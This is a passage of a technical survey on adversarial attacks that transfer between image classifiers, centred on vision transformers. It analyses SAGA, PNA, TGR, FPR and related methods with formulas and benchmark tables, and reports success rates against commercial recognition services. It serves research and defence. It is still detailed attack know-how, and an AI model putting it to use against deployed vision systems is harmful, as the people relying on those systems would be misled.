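The direction in which examples transfer better varies. On CIFAR-100, examples made on ViT-L/16 fooled ResNet-56 9.9% of the time, while those made on ResNet-56 fooled ViT-L/16 15.3% of the time.

### Why a mixed pair looks safe

If examples rarely transfer between families, a defender might combine two families and pick one model at random to classify each input. Mahmood and colleagues considered a pair made up of the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 and BiT-152x4. A white-box MI-FGSM attack on the transformer always fools it, and the resulting examples fool the BiT model 26.3% of the time. The expected success rate against the pair is therefore

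$$\frac{100\% + 26.3\%}{2} = 63.15\%$$

Adding the second model appears to raise robust accuracy from zero to 36.85%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is higher still, at 56.75%, when the attacker starts from the BiT model.

Mahmood and colleagues give this sum in order to refute it. It assumes that the attacker follows the gradient of only one model, but someone with the weights of both can try to raise both losses at once. Write $L_v$ and $L_k$ for the losses of the transformer and the convolutional network, and $w_v$ and $w_k$ for the importance that the attacker gives each. The quantity to maximise is $w_v L_v + w_k L_k$, and its gradient is

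$$w_v\, g_v + w_k\, g_k$$

Where the two gradients have the same sign, a step in that direction should raise both losses. Where they disagree, the larger weighted entry decides the direction. The Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) adds one more factor, a map $\phi$ of where the transformer attends:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s\cdot\text{sign}\big(w_k\, g_k + w_v\,\phi \odot g_v\big)$$

Here $s$ is the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies two images entry by entry. The attack also keeps the total change within the budget.

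The map comes from attention rollout, a method of estimating how much each patch contributes to the final tokens. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer to give a table $\bar{A}_l$, mixes that table equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results for all the layers. SAGA then multiplies by the image itself:

$$\phi = \Big(\prod_l \big[\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I\big]\Big) \odot x$$

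In a model with two layers and two patches, the class token might give 80% of its attention to patch A and 20% to patch B in both layers, while each patch attends only to itself. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix makes the class token's row 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Multiplying the two layers gives 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, so A scores four times as high as B. This rollout product has one row and one column per token. To turn it into a map of the image, researchers usually take the class token's row, arrange its patch values in a grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

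SAGA had a success rate of 74.0% on CIFAR-10 and 84.4% on CIFAR-100, both against ViT-L/16 paired with BiT-101x3, and 91.8% on ImageNet. It clearly beat the naive sum on ImageNet. Its advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the naive sum succeeded about 69% of the time, because MI-FGSM examples made on the transformer alone already fooled BiT-101x3 44.7% of the time.

SAGA needs both models' weights. The CIFAR-10 pair did better, with a robust accuracy of 57%, against an attacker who had all the training data but had to train a surrogate on the pair's outputs. Mahmood and colleagues also found that the pair resisted query attacks much better than a single model did.

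### Does the attention map help?

Attention weights are positive and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no entry of the map is negative. Multiplying a gradient entry by a positive number doesn't change its sign, and SAGA uses only the sign. Against a transformer alone, SAGA would therefore take the same steps with or without the map, except at pixels with value zero, where the map sets the gradient to zero.

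The map can make a difference only in the blend, and there mainly where the two models disagree. At such a pixel value, the transformer's gradient decides the direction if

$$w_v\,\phi_i\,|g_{v,i}| > w_k\,|g_{k,i}|$$

Suppose the weighted entries are +3 for the transformer and −2 for the convolutional network. Without the map, the attack raises the pixel value. If the map's entry is 0.5, the transformer's contribution falls to +1.5 and the attack lowers the value instead. The map thus gives the transformer more influence over the patches it attends to and the convolutional network more influence over the others.

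It isn't obvious that this should help. The transformer's gradient already includes each pixel's effect on the loss through the attention weights, so the map counts attention a second time. Multiplying by $x$ also gives the transformer's gradient more weight at bright pixels than at dark ones, regardless of how much those pixels affect its loss.

The published comparisons don't settle the question. The main paper's "basic" attack blends the gradients without tuned weights or the map, so its lower success rate could be due to either omission. The supplement varies only the weights:

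| Pair and dataset | Weights, transformer / other model | Robust accuracy, transformer | Robust accuracy, other model | Success rate on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 52.5% |
| | 0.9998 / 0.0002 | 27.3% | 24.7% | 74.0% |
| ViT and ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 7.3% | 38.3% | 77.2% |
| | 0.01 / 0.99 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 3.7% | 48.9% | 73.7% |
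| | 0.9985 / 0.0015 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 84.4% |
| ViT and BiT, ImageNet | 0.5 / 0.5 | 56.7% | 0.2% | 71.5% |
| | 0.99 / 0.01 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 87.3% |

An attacker has to tune the weights for each combination of models. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the BiT model's gradient far outweighs the transformer's, so the attack hardly affects the transformer. A ratio of 5,000 to 1 in favor of the transformer restores the balance. When the transformer is paired with ResNet-164, the ratio has to be about 100 to 1 in favor of the ResNet.

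Two of the results look wrong. The ImageNet success rate is 87.3% in this table but 91.8% in the main paper. On CIFAR-100, giving the transformer far more weight weakened the attack on the transformer and strengthened it on the BiT model, the reverse of every other pair. The entries for the two models may have been swapped in one row.

SAGA shows that blending gradients can fool a pair of models with different architectures. It gives no evidence that attention rollout contributes to that result, because no row of its table keeps the tuned weights and removes the rollout map. A fair test would replace the map with a constant and retune the weights.

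### Adjusting the blend at every step

SAGA uses the same weights for every image and every step, even though the balance between the two gradients can change during the attack. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) introduced Auto-SAGA, which adjusts the weights by gradient descent after each step, based on how far each model is from misclassifying the image. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so its true derivative can't guide this adjustment. Auto-SAGA uses the derivative of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

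Xu and colleagues tested Auto-SAGA on pairs in which at least one model was a spiking neural network, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses instead of continuous values. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled both models, a stricter rule than the average used for SAGA. On CIFAR-10, for ViT-L/16 paired with a spiking ResNet, the best attack based on a single model succeeded 12.5% of the time. SAGA with equal weights reached 23.9%, and Auto-SAGA reached 93.8%. For the corresponding ImageNet pair, the three rates were 66.1%, 73.7% and 97.3%.

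The benefit of automatic adjustment is smaller than these results suggest, because the comparison used SAGA without its tuned weights. Auto-SAGA was also far weaker against adversarially trained models. On one pair of spiking networks, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the best single-model attack.

The experiments also give indirect evidence about whether the attention map matters. For a model without attention, Auto-SAGA sets every entry of the map to 1. Xu and colleagues paired the same four spiking networks with each of two other models on CIFAR-10, and the average success rate was 89.7% with ViT-L/16, a transformer, and 90.3% with BiT-101x3, which has no attention. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the map is useless, but well-chosen weights seem to be enough for a strong attack without it.

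### Choosing a surrogate

An attacker without the target's weights can't blend its gradient and needs a good surrogate. The best one may be the model whose weights the target started from. Xu and colleagues made examples on an ordinary VGG-16 and tested them on spiking versions. The examples succeeded up to 98.6% of the time against versions that started from the ordinary network's weights, and 65.4% of the time against versions trained from scratch. Similarly, a public ViT is probably a good surrogate for models fine-tuned from it.

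If no such relative is available, the surrogate's training can matter more than its architecture. In the supplement, Mahmood and colleagues attacked ViT-L/16 with surrogates trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, using labels from the target. The target's robust accuracy was 84.4% with a VGG-16 surrogate and 92.4% with a ViT-B/32 surrogate, even though ViT-B/32 belongs to the target's family. Pretraining the same ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-21K reduced the target's robust accuracy to 53.0%. Without pretraining, it probably learned too little from so few images to be a useful surrogate.

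#### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but it can also make examples created on that model better at fooling others. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. The main experiment used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged over progressively brighter copies of the image, within a budget of 16/255.

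| Target accuracy under attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by six points more than ordinary surrogates did. Against adversarially trained targets, the difference was 35 points. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images (the adversarially trained convolutional networks in the full collection classified between 57% and 69% of them correctly), but this can't explain the 35-point difference, because both kinds of surrogate attacked the same targets.

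Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on the same visible features. They mapped which pixels influenced a network's answer for a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained network responded to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responded more to feather texture and background. Changes to features that many models use should transfer better, which agrees with the first-order account. But the evidence is a handful of pictures, and they didn't measure whether the gradients align.

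The result also depends on the size of the attack. The models were trained against changes of up to 2/255 and tested at eight times that limit. A robust model can block most small changes and still be useful for finding large ones that fool other models. Ordinary surrogates also did well when they closely resembled the target, as with DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, so an adversarially trained surrogate is most useful to an attacker who doesn't know what the target is.

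#### Searching in a compressed image space

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changes the space in which the attacker searches, rather than the surrogate. It uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The attack alters the code over 150 steps to raise the surrogate's loss on the decoded image. At each step it averages the loss over four random resizings and crops, and every ten steps it smooths the change to the code.

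The decoder acts as a filter on the surrogate's gradient. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the decoded pixels with respect to the code. The chain rule turns the pixel gradient $g$ into a gradient $J^T g$ for the code. A small step along that gradient then changes the image in the direction

$$J J^T g$$

This product removes directions that the decoder can't easily generate. The formula is only approximate, because the actual attack rescales its steps with the Adam optimiser. The decoder mostly generates smooth patterns, so the attack loses much of the fine noise that would fool only the surrogate. Smoother changes should help most when a convolutional surrogate is used to attack a transformer, because the ViT's advantage in Shao and colleagues' tests was limited to fine detail.

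With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the results fit this prediction. The latent attack fooled ViT-B/16 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best of seven rival methods. Averaged over four transformer-based models, the latent attack succeeded 86.5% of the time and the best rival 72.8%. The best rival did slightly better on most of the convolutional targets. On VGG-16, for example, it reached 98.2%, compared with 92.8% for the latent attack. The reported overall averages include the surrogate, and excluding it lowers them from 89.9% to 88.7% for the latent attack and from 83.4% to 81.3% for the best rival.

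The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the latent attack doesn't strictly enforce its budget of 16/255. It adds a penalty to the loss for larger changes, then uses the decoded image without clipping it. Compressing and rebuilding a picture also alters some pixels before the attack begins. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the latent attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 is 93.7%, while no other attack exceeds 38.8%. This lead could come from smoother perturbations or from larger ones. Clipping the final images to the budget and testing them again would show how much of the lead remains.

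## Why do attacks transfer better when attention gradients are cut or damped?

Attacks that drop or shrink the part of the input gradient that runs through the attention weights often transfer far better to other models than attacks that use the exact gradient. They are sometimes weaker on the surrogate itself, where the exact gradient gives the steepest way to raise the loss.

For example, suppose that the surrogate's value path contributes +2 to the gradient for one pixel value and its attention-weight path contributes −3. The total is −1, so an exact attack lowers the pixel value. On a target that processes content similarly but attends to different patches, the two contributions might be +2 and +1, so the attack should raise the pixel value instead. Dropping the surrogate's attention-weight path leaves +2, which has the correct sign for the target. The example only works if transformers'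 value paths are more alike than their attention-weight paths, which isn't obvious.

### Cutting the path

Wei and colleagues tested the idea with Pay No Attention (PNA), an attack that computes the attention weights as usual but treats them as constants during backpropagation. The weights still change from step to step as the image changes, but the gradient leaves out the image's effect on them.

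They ran I-FGSM on ViT-B/16 for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using 2,000 ImageNet images. They split the 12 attention blocks into three groups of four and tried all eight ways of keeping or cutting each group's attention gradients. The more attention gradients they kept, the worse the adversarial examples transferred. The average success rate on other models was 29.92% with all the attention gradients and 42.47% with none. Another table gives 26.97% for what seems to be the same baseline, so the gain is 12.6 or 15.5 points, depending on which baseline figure is used.

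The Skip Gradient Method, a similar but earlier technique for ResNets, multiplies the gradient from each residual block by a factor below 1, so more of the total gradient comes through the skip connections. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 from 38.3% to 46.5%. ResNet-50 has no attention, so damping must help for some reason that isn't specific to attention.

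PNA's gain is also surprisingly large. Lovisotto and colleagues estimate that the gradient PNA removes is typically about 20 times weaker than the one it keeps, so removing it should rarely change the sign of a component of the total gradient.

### Attacking some of the patches at a time

Wei and colleagues combined PNA with PatchOut, which perturbs a random 130 of the image's 196 patches at each step. The model sees the original pixels in the other 66, so the attack can't rely on every patch being altered at once. They also added a term to the loss that rewards a larger l2 distance from the original image. These are the average success rates with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate:

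| Added to I-FGSM | Other transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% |
| Distance term | 37.8% | 16.6% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| PatchOut and distance term | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| PNA and distance term | 49.7% | 22.4% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% |

PNA helps the most of any single component, but the distance term, which isn't specific to transformers, adds almost 11 points on other transformers. Much of the combined attack's success therefore comes from making larger changes within the same l-infinity budget.

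PatchOut's own gain can't come from larger perturbations. Each step moves a pixel value by 1.6/255, and a patch takes part in about two-thirds of the ten steps, so on average it can move by at most 10.6/255, compared with 16/255 without PatchOut. The distance term may make up for this, because its gradient always points away from the original image, even in patches that PatchOut has left out. If the attack takes the sign of the combined gradient, as I-FGSM does, pixels in those patches keep moving by the full 1.6/255 per step in the direction they had already moved. This would explain why PatchOut and the distance term together gain more than the sum of their separate gains.

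Cutting gradients can make an attack less successful on the surrogate. When Ren and colleagues ran the full combination on CaiT-S, a deeper vision transformer, the attack's success rate on CaiT-S fell from 98.8% to 88.2%, while its average on 12 other models rose only from 60.3% to 64.4%.

### Removing the extremes

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, kept most of the gradient and removed its most extreme entries. Their method, TGR, uses token gradients, which are the gradients of the loss with respect to each token's representation inside the model. During backpropagation, TGR changes the gradient in three places: the attention map (a head's full table of attention weights), the projection that produces queries, keys and values, and the MLP block.

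In the projection and the MLP block, TGR takes one channel at a time, which is one position in every token's list of numbers, and sets the highest and lowest gradients across all tokens to zero. In the attention map, it finds the highest and lowest gradients for each head and zeroes the whole rows and columns that contain them. A map for 197 tokens has 38,809 entries, and two rows and two columns hold 784 of them, or about 2%.

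TGR also multiplies the gradient by 0.25 in the attention map and the MLP block, and by 0.75 in the projection. Scaling every path equally would not change a sign step, but TGR leaves the skip connections at full strength. Gradient that passes back through three MLP blocks is scaled to 1/64 of its size, so the attack relies more on paths through fewer blocks. Within an attention block, the value path keeps 75% of its strength because it passes only through the projection. The attention-weight path also passes through the attention map and keeps only 19%, so TGR is partly a milder form of PNA.

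Zhang and colleagues compared it with other methods on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255, ten steps and momentum throughout. Their surrogates included PiT, which merges tokens as the image moves through the model, and Visformer, which mixes attention with convolution. Averaging their results over the seven transformers other than the surrogate gives:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | Skip Gradient Method | PNA | TGR |
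|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9% | 62.4% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| PiT-B | 36.7% | 51.1% | 61.6% | 63.9% | 78.7% |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 79.2% | 84.8% |
| Visformer-S | 42.5% | 55.2% | 37.3% | 54.9% | 62.7% |

TGR has the best average for every surrogate. PNA's advantage is less clear, because VMI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient without changing anything inside the model, does about as well as PNA when the surrogate is ViT-B/16 or Visformer-S. From ViT-B/16 to four ordinary convolutional networks, VMI-FGSM averages 41.3% and TGR only slightly more, at 42.7%.

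#### Which part of the gradient matters?

Zhang and colleagues also applied TGR to one component of ViT-B/16 at a time. Applying it only to the attention map raised the average attack success rate on other transformers from 49.9% to 62.7%. Applying it only to the query, key and value projection gave 59.0%, and applying it only to the MLP block gave 51.2%. These figures exclude the surrogate, which the paper's averages include. They assume a 100% success rate on the surrogate, since I-FGSM-style attacks fool it almost every time.

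The first of these results almost exactly matches PNA's 62.8%. Cutting the attention-weight path completely seems no better than removing its extremes and keeping a quarter of the rest. Extreme entries may also explain how such a weak path can do so much harm. There could be a few of them despite the median factor of 20, and they could change the sign of many pixel gradients, because each token gradient spreads over all 768 numbers in its patch and each layer passes it on to other tokens.

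The gain from the projection suggests that the value path also hurts transfer, since the values' gradient passes through the projection too. TGR also works without attention. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the feature maps of a ResNet, transfer to Inception-ResNet-v2, another convolutional network, rose from 50.8% to 67.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower gradient variance. They argue that extreme token gradients reflect unstable features of one model and pull the attack towards poor local peaks. They measured the variance in ViT-B/16 while the attacks ran:

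| Average gradient variance | Last four layers | Middle four | First four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 7.5 | 37.6 | 70.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 4.0 | 19.1 | 34.0 |
| TGR | 1.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

Backpropagation starts at the last layers, so the variance grows as the gradient moves towards the image. The raw variance figures are weak evidence, though, because shrinking a gradient also shrinks its variance. Multiplying every gradient by 0.25 would divide the variance by 16 without changing a sign-based attack.

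The growth from the last layers to the first is a better measure, because uniform scaling wouldn't change it. It is 9.5-fold for MI-FGSM, 8.5-fold for VMI-FGSM and 3.9-fold for TGR. But TGR shrinks the gradient again at every layer, which would slow the growth whether or not the extremes mattered. VMI-FGSM barely slows the growth, yet it transfers about as well as PNA.

#### Shrinking the extremes instead

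The largest token gradient may belong to an important feature, one that other models use as well. Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, therefore objected to setting it to zero. Their method, Adaptive Token Tuning, multiplies it by

$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\Phi_l}{\Phi_{l+1}}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi_l$ is the variance of the token gradients in layer $l$, $\gamma$ is a fixed factor between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the adjustment. If the variance is the same in two neighbouring layers, the factor is $\gamma$. If the variance quadruples from layer $l+1$ back to layer $l$, the factor falls to $\gamma - \lambda$.

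The method also cuts attention gradients completely, but only in the deep layers. Its version of PatchOut is less random because it tends to keep the patches that matter most to the model's answer, and it leaves out more patches as the attack goes on. Ming and colleagues report an average gain of 10.1% over earlier methods, with 4.9% on transformers and 12.8% on convolutional networks.

### Disturbing attention on the way forward

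PNA and TGR leave the model's predictions alone and change only backpropagation. Ren and colleagues instead altered the forward pass, in a method called Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR). Its first part multiplies the attention weights by random numbers and applies softmax again:

$$A' = \text{softmax}(A \odot M)$$

For ViT-B, each entry of $M$ is a random number between −24 and 26. If a token has attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the matching entries of $M$ are 20, −10 and 5, the products are 13.4, −2.4 and 0.45, and the second softmax gives the first token nearly all the attention. If the first entry is −20 instead, the first token gets almost none and the third gets about 95%. When a token spreads its attention evenly over 197 tokens, the attention changes much less, because each weight is about 0.005 and the largest possible product is about 0.13.

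The attack therefore has to work on a model whose heads sometimes follow their usual attention patterns more strongly and sometimes not at all. Ren and colleagues see this variation as simulating unknown models. It also weakens the attention gradients, because extreme weights saturate the second softmax.

Their results allow a rough separation of the two effects. On five chosen blocks of ViT-B, they compared randomly disturbing the attention maps with cutting the attention gradients. MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 50.9% on other models. Cutting the gradients raised it to 60.6%, and disturbing the maps raised it to 80.3%. If weakening the gradients has no more effect than cutting them, it accounts for at most a third of the improvement from disturbing the maps. Ren and colleagues likewise conclude that vanishing gradients help but that the relationship isn't simple.

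The second part of FPR doesn't target attention weights at all. It replaces the output of every attention and MLP block with a running total of its outputs over the steps of the attack:

$$\widehat{E}_t = \eta\,\widehat{E}_{t-1} + s\,E_t$$

For ViT-B, $\eta$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.8. This part alone raised the success rate on other transformers from 51.6% to 78.4%, compared with 82.1% for disturbing the attention maps and 84.7% for the two together. If the attack treats the earlier outputs as constants, the current output passes back only 80% of its gradient, so this part also damps each block relative to its skip connection.

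#### Using redundant heads

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* that ViTs do more computation than they need. Many heads attend to similar regions, and a model can lose some tokens or heads with little drop in accuracy. An attack that still works after random changes to these parts should depend less on any one of them.

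One of their changes sets a random share of the attention scores to zero before softmax. They call this dropping attention weights, but a token with a score of zero still gets some weight after softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, zeroing the first lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.21 and raises the second from 0.24 to 0.58. As the share of zeroed scores increased, the attack's success on other models rose and then fell, and the best share differed for each target. Success on the surrogate stayed high until the share passed 40%.

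Another change shuffles attention maps between heads, so a head mixes its own values using another head's weights. More shuffling generally improved transfer, though shuffling every head in half the layers was too much. Liu and colleagues also mix in tokens from the clean image, average several versions of the MLP block with different neurons switched off, and learn extra tokens that make the surrogate harder to attack. Their full method, LL2S, learns during the attack which changes to apply in each block.

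### Attacks that add gradient

Adding attention gradients can also improve transfer, which suggests that they are not simply harmful. In *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) left the forward pass unchanged but gave backpropagation extra connections, which carry gradient from deeper attention maps and MLP blocks to earlier layers. They report that transfer improved by 8.2% between ViTs and by 7.2% from ViTs to convolutional networks, compared with the best earlier methods.

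This could be consistent with TGR if the problem is the number of blocks the gradient passes through, rather than attention itself. The measured variance was lowest in the last layers, so shortcuts from there would add relatively clean gradient to the noisier gradient that has passed through every block. However, Adaptive Token Tuning fits this explanation poorly, because it cuts attention gradients in the deep layers and also improves transfer.

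The self-ensemble attack, an older method from *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), shortens the gradient's path in another way. It passes the class token from every layer through the same classification head, which turns one ViT into a set of classifiers of different depths, and attacks them all together. An optional step first fine-tunes the class tokens so that the early ones are easier to classify.

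The method is limited on transformers that have few class tokens or none. Wei and colleagues tested it without refinement, using four surrogates. Its success rate on other transformers averaged 32.2%, compared with 26.2% for I-FGSM and 58.7% for their own combined attack. They left out refinement because it needs the ImageNet training set and extra computation, so the test doesn't measure the full method.

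#### Steering attention on purpose

Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, use the gradients that PNA discards. Their attack, A-SAGE, is designed to spread out the model's attention as well as change its answer. To spread attention, it maximises the entropy of the attention weights, which is highest when a token attends equally to all the others. Entropy depends only on the attention weights, so in each layer its gradient has to start along the attention-weight path. Another term in the attack's objective changes which patches appear responsible for the answer under a standard explanation method.

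With a version of DeiT as the surrogate, the two terms together raised the average success rate from 76.0% to 83.0% on transformers and from 30.6% to 39.9% on convolutional networks. The transformer averages seem to include the surrogate, because the full attack averages 80.6% on the seven other transformers. Attention gradients can therefore help transfer when they serve a goal that applies to any transformer, such as scattering attention. PNA removes them when they serve only the surrogate's classification loss, which may be why both methods can work.

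The benefit depends on the surrogate model. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, A-SAGE did worse than PNA on six of the seven other transformers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the entropy term helps less here because ViT-B's attention is already diffuse.

#### Averaging the whole gradient

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, keep every path and average the gradient over several images. They use integrated gradients, which sum the gradient at points along a straight line from a baseline image $b$ to the input $x$:

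$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\xi(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\xi$$

The baseline is usually black, which makes $b_i = 0$. Since $x_i$ is never negative, the result then has the same sign as the average gradient over darker copies of the image. Ma and colleagues approximate this average with 20 copies and add momentum.

They argue that the attack transfers because integrated gradients are more similar across models than ordinary gradients are, but the averaging alone may explain it. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack and an older one that averages gradients over rescaled pixel values both have an average success rate of 47.9%. On ViT, the success rate is 24.8% for this attack and 24.5% for the older one.

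With DeiT-B as the surrogate, Ma and colleagues' attack beat plain MI-FGSM by 21.9 points on transformers and 30.1 points on convolutional networks. It beat the refined self-ensemble attack with momentum by 6.8 and 10.9 points, respectively. An attacker can therefore greatly improve transfer without removing any attention gradient.

### Which explanation fits?

Most of these papers explain the better transfer as reduced overfitting to the surrogate. This fits the finding that success on the surrogate stays level or falls while transfer improves. But without evidence that the discarded gradient is specific to the surrogate, the explanation mostly restates the result. A direct test would split the surrogate's input gradient into the part that passes through the attention weights and the part that doesn't, then measure how well each aligns with the target's gradient. Wei and colleagues compared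 only success rates.

They offer a second explanation, based on interactions between patches. Let $\Delta L$ be the rise in loss from a change to the image, and let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be changes to two patches. In the simplest case, their interaction is

$$\Delta L(\delta_a + \delta_b) - \Delta L(\delta_a) - \Delta L(\delta_b)$$

If changes to two patches raise the loss by 1 each when made separately and by 5 when made together, their interaction is 3, the increase beyond the sum of their separate effects. Earlier work on convolutional networks found that perturbations with strong interactions transfer badly, perhaps because another model may combine the patches differently. Attention weights determine how patches combine, so ignoring their gradient should produce changes that work more independently.

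Wei and colleagues' own comparison gives this account little support. An attack that directly penalises interactions averaged 27.1% on other transformers, compared with 26.2% for I-FGSM. The penalty may be a poor way to reduce interactions in a ViT, but if interactions were the main obstacle, one would still expect a larger gain.

Gradient variance explains why TGR works on ResNets and why removing a few extreme gradients works as well as cutting the whole attention-weight path. It doesn't explain why VMI-FGSM does so well even though its variance still grows steeply, or why FPR's random disturbance helps much more than removing the gradient.

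Averaging over many slightly different models explains more of these results. Random attention maps, shuffled heads, missing patches and darker images all force the attack to work under varying conditions, as Dong and colleagues' attack on several surrogates did. Features that only one version of the surrogate uses then tend to cancel out. Cutting or damping the attention-weight path instead helps by removing a source of extreme and probably unreliable entries from each gradient. On this reading, attention is a convenient place to intervene but only one cause of poor transfer.

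### How much do the methods gain on equal terms?

Wang and colleagues ran most of these methods with the same images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They generated the adversarial examples on ViT and tested them on eight ordinary models and five defences, including adversarial training and filters that try to remove the perturbation. Their overall averages include ViT, so the table also gives averages without it.

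| Method | Average, all 13 | Without ViT | PiT, Visformer and Swin | Four convolutional networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 53.6% | 50.1% | 59.6% | 58.3% | 37.9% |
| Self-ensemble with refinement | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 69.2% | 41.4% |
| Virtual Dense Connection | 59.3% | 55.9% | 68.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| TGR | 61.7% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| FPR | 62.1% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 73.1% | 44.5% |
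| Adaptive Token Tuning | 63.9% | 60.9% | 75.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| LL2S | 75.6% | 73.6% | 85.8% | 84.3% | 57.7% |

The self-ensemble method uses its own refined surrogate and fools the standard ViT only 66.3% of the time, so its average drops less when ViT is left out. Two other methods scored below PNA. One, which disrupts patch-level attention and sensitive embeddings, averaged 47.3% and fooled Swin 8.4% of the time. Disrupting the surrogate's attention evidently doesn't guarantee transfer to another transformer.

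LL2S has a clear lead, but it combines five kinds of change and chooses among them during the attack, so its score can't show which change matters most. The comparison also leaves out a plain MI-FGSM attack from ViT, so it ranks the methods without showing how much any of them improves on that baseline.

The ranking sometimes contradicts the original papers. In Ren and colleagues' tests, FPR beat TGR on every target model, averaging 84.3% to TGR's 76.9% with ViT-B as the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FPR was less than half a percentage point ahead overall and lost to TGR on all three transformers. On Swin, for example, Ren and colleagues report 88.5% for FPR and 81.1% for TGR, while Wang and colleagues report 71.0% and 75.1%.

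Tuning may explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues chose the blocks, the strength of the disturbance and the running-total settings separately for each surrogate. With ViT-B as the surrogate, picking the same number of blocks at random lowered success on other transformers from 84.7% to 67.7%. Disturbing the attention maps in all 12 blocks, without the running total, lowered it to 34.1%, well below the rate for MI-FGSM. An attacker who can't query the target can't tune on it, though tuning on other public models might work nearly as well.

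The choice of blocks also affects competing methods. TGR averaged 77.6% on other transformers when it changed every block, as it normally does, but 65.6% when it changed only the five blocks chosen for FPR. The comparison that helped to separate the effects of forward and backward changes used those five blocks, so it probably understates what changing the gradients alone can do.

Ren and colleagues also tested both attacks on two commercial image-recognition services. FPR fooled Baidu's 86% of the time and Aliyun's 80%, while TGR fooled each 78% of the time. They used only 50 images, so FPR's lead was four images on Baidu and one on Aliyun.

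Baselines differ even more between papers. For PNA examples made on CaiT-S and tested on ViT-B, Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of 15.8%, while Zhang and colleagues report 82.4% in the TGR paper. For MI-FGSM, the rates are 14.8% and 70.9%. Both groups used a budget of 16/255 and a similar number of steps, so small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain the gap. A-SAGE's own rate for this pair is 79.4%, far above the first PNA result but slightly below the second. Zheng and colleagues' table also appears to contain a copying error, because one row gives MI-FGSM the same 99.2% on ViT-B as on its DeiT surrogate, but no more than 65% on any other target.

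Wang and colleagues also criticize earlier papers across the field for comparing new attacks with weak or unsuitable baselines. In their tests, several gradient-based attacks published after VMI-FGSM fail to beat it.

The benchmark's strongest attack on transformers, OPS, uses a ResNet-50 as its surrogate and has no component designed for attention. It averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations of the image. OPS fooled ViT 90.6% of the time, PiT 95.3% and Swin 96.3%. LL2S, with a transformer as its surrogate, fooled PiT 80.6% of the time and Swin 92.7%.

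## How can an attacker estimate a gradient that it cannot compute?

An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can still estimate its gradient if the model returns scores. Methods differ mainly in how much information they get from each query to the model.

The attacker first has to turn the scores into a loss. Services usually return probabilities, but the logarithm of a probability is the raw score $z_i$ minus a constant that is the same for every class. The constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one logarithm from another:

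$$f(x) = \max_{i\neq y}\log p_i(x) - \log p_y(x) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i(x) - z_y(x)$$

A white-box attacker can maximise this same margin, and the model misclassifies the image once $f$ rises above zero. An untargeted attacker therefore needs only the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable incorrect class.

### One pixel value at a time

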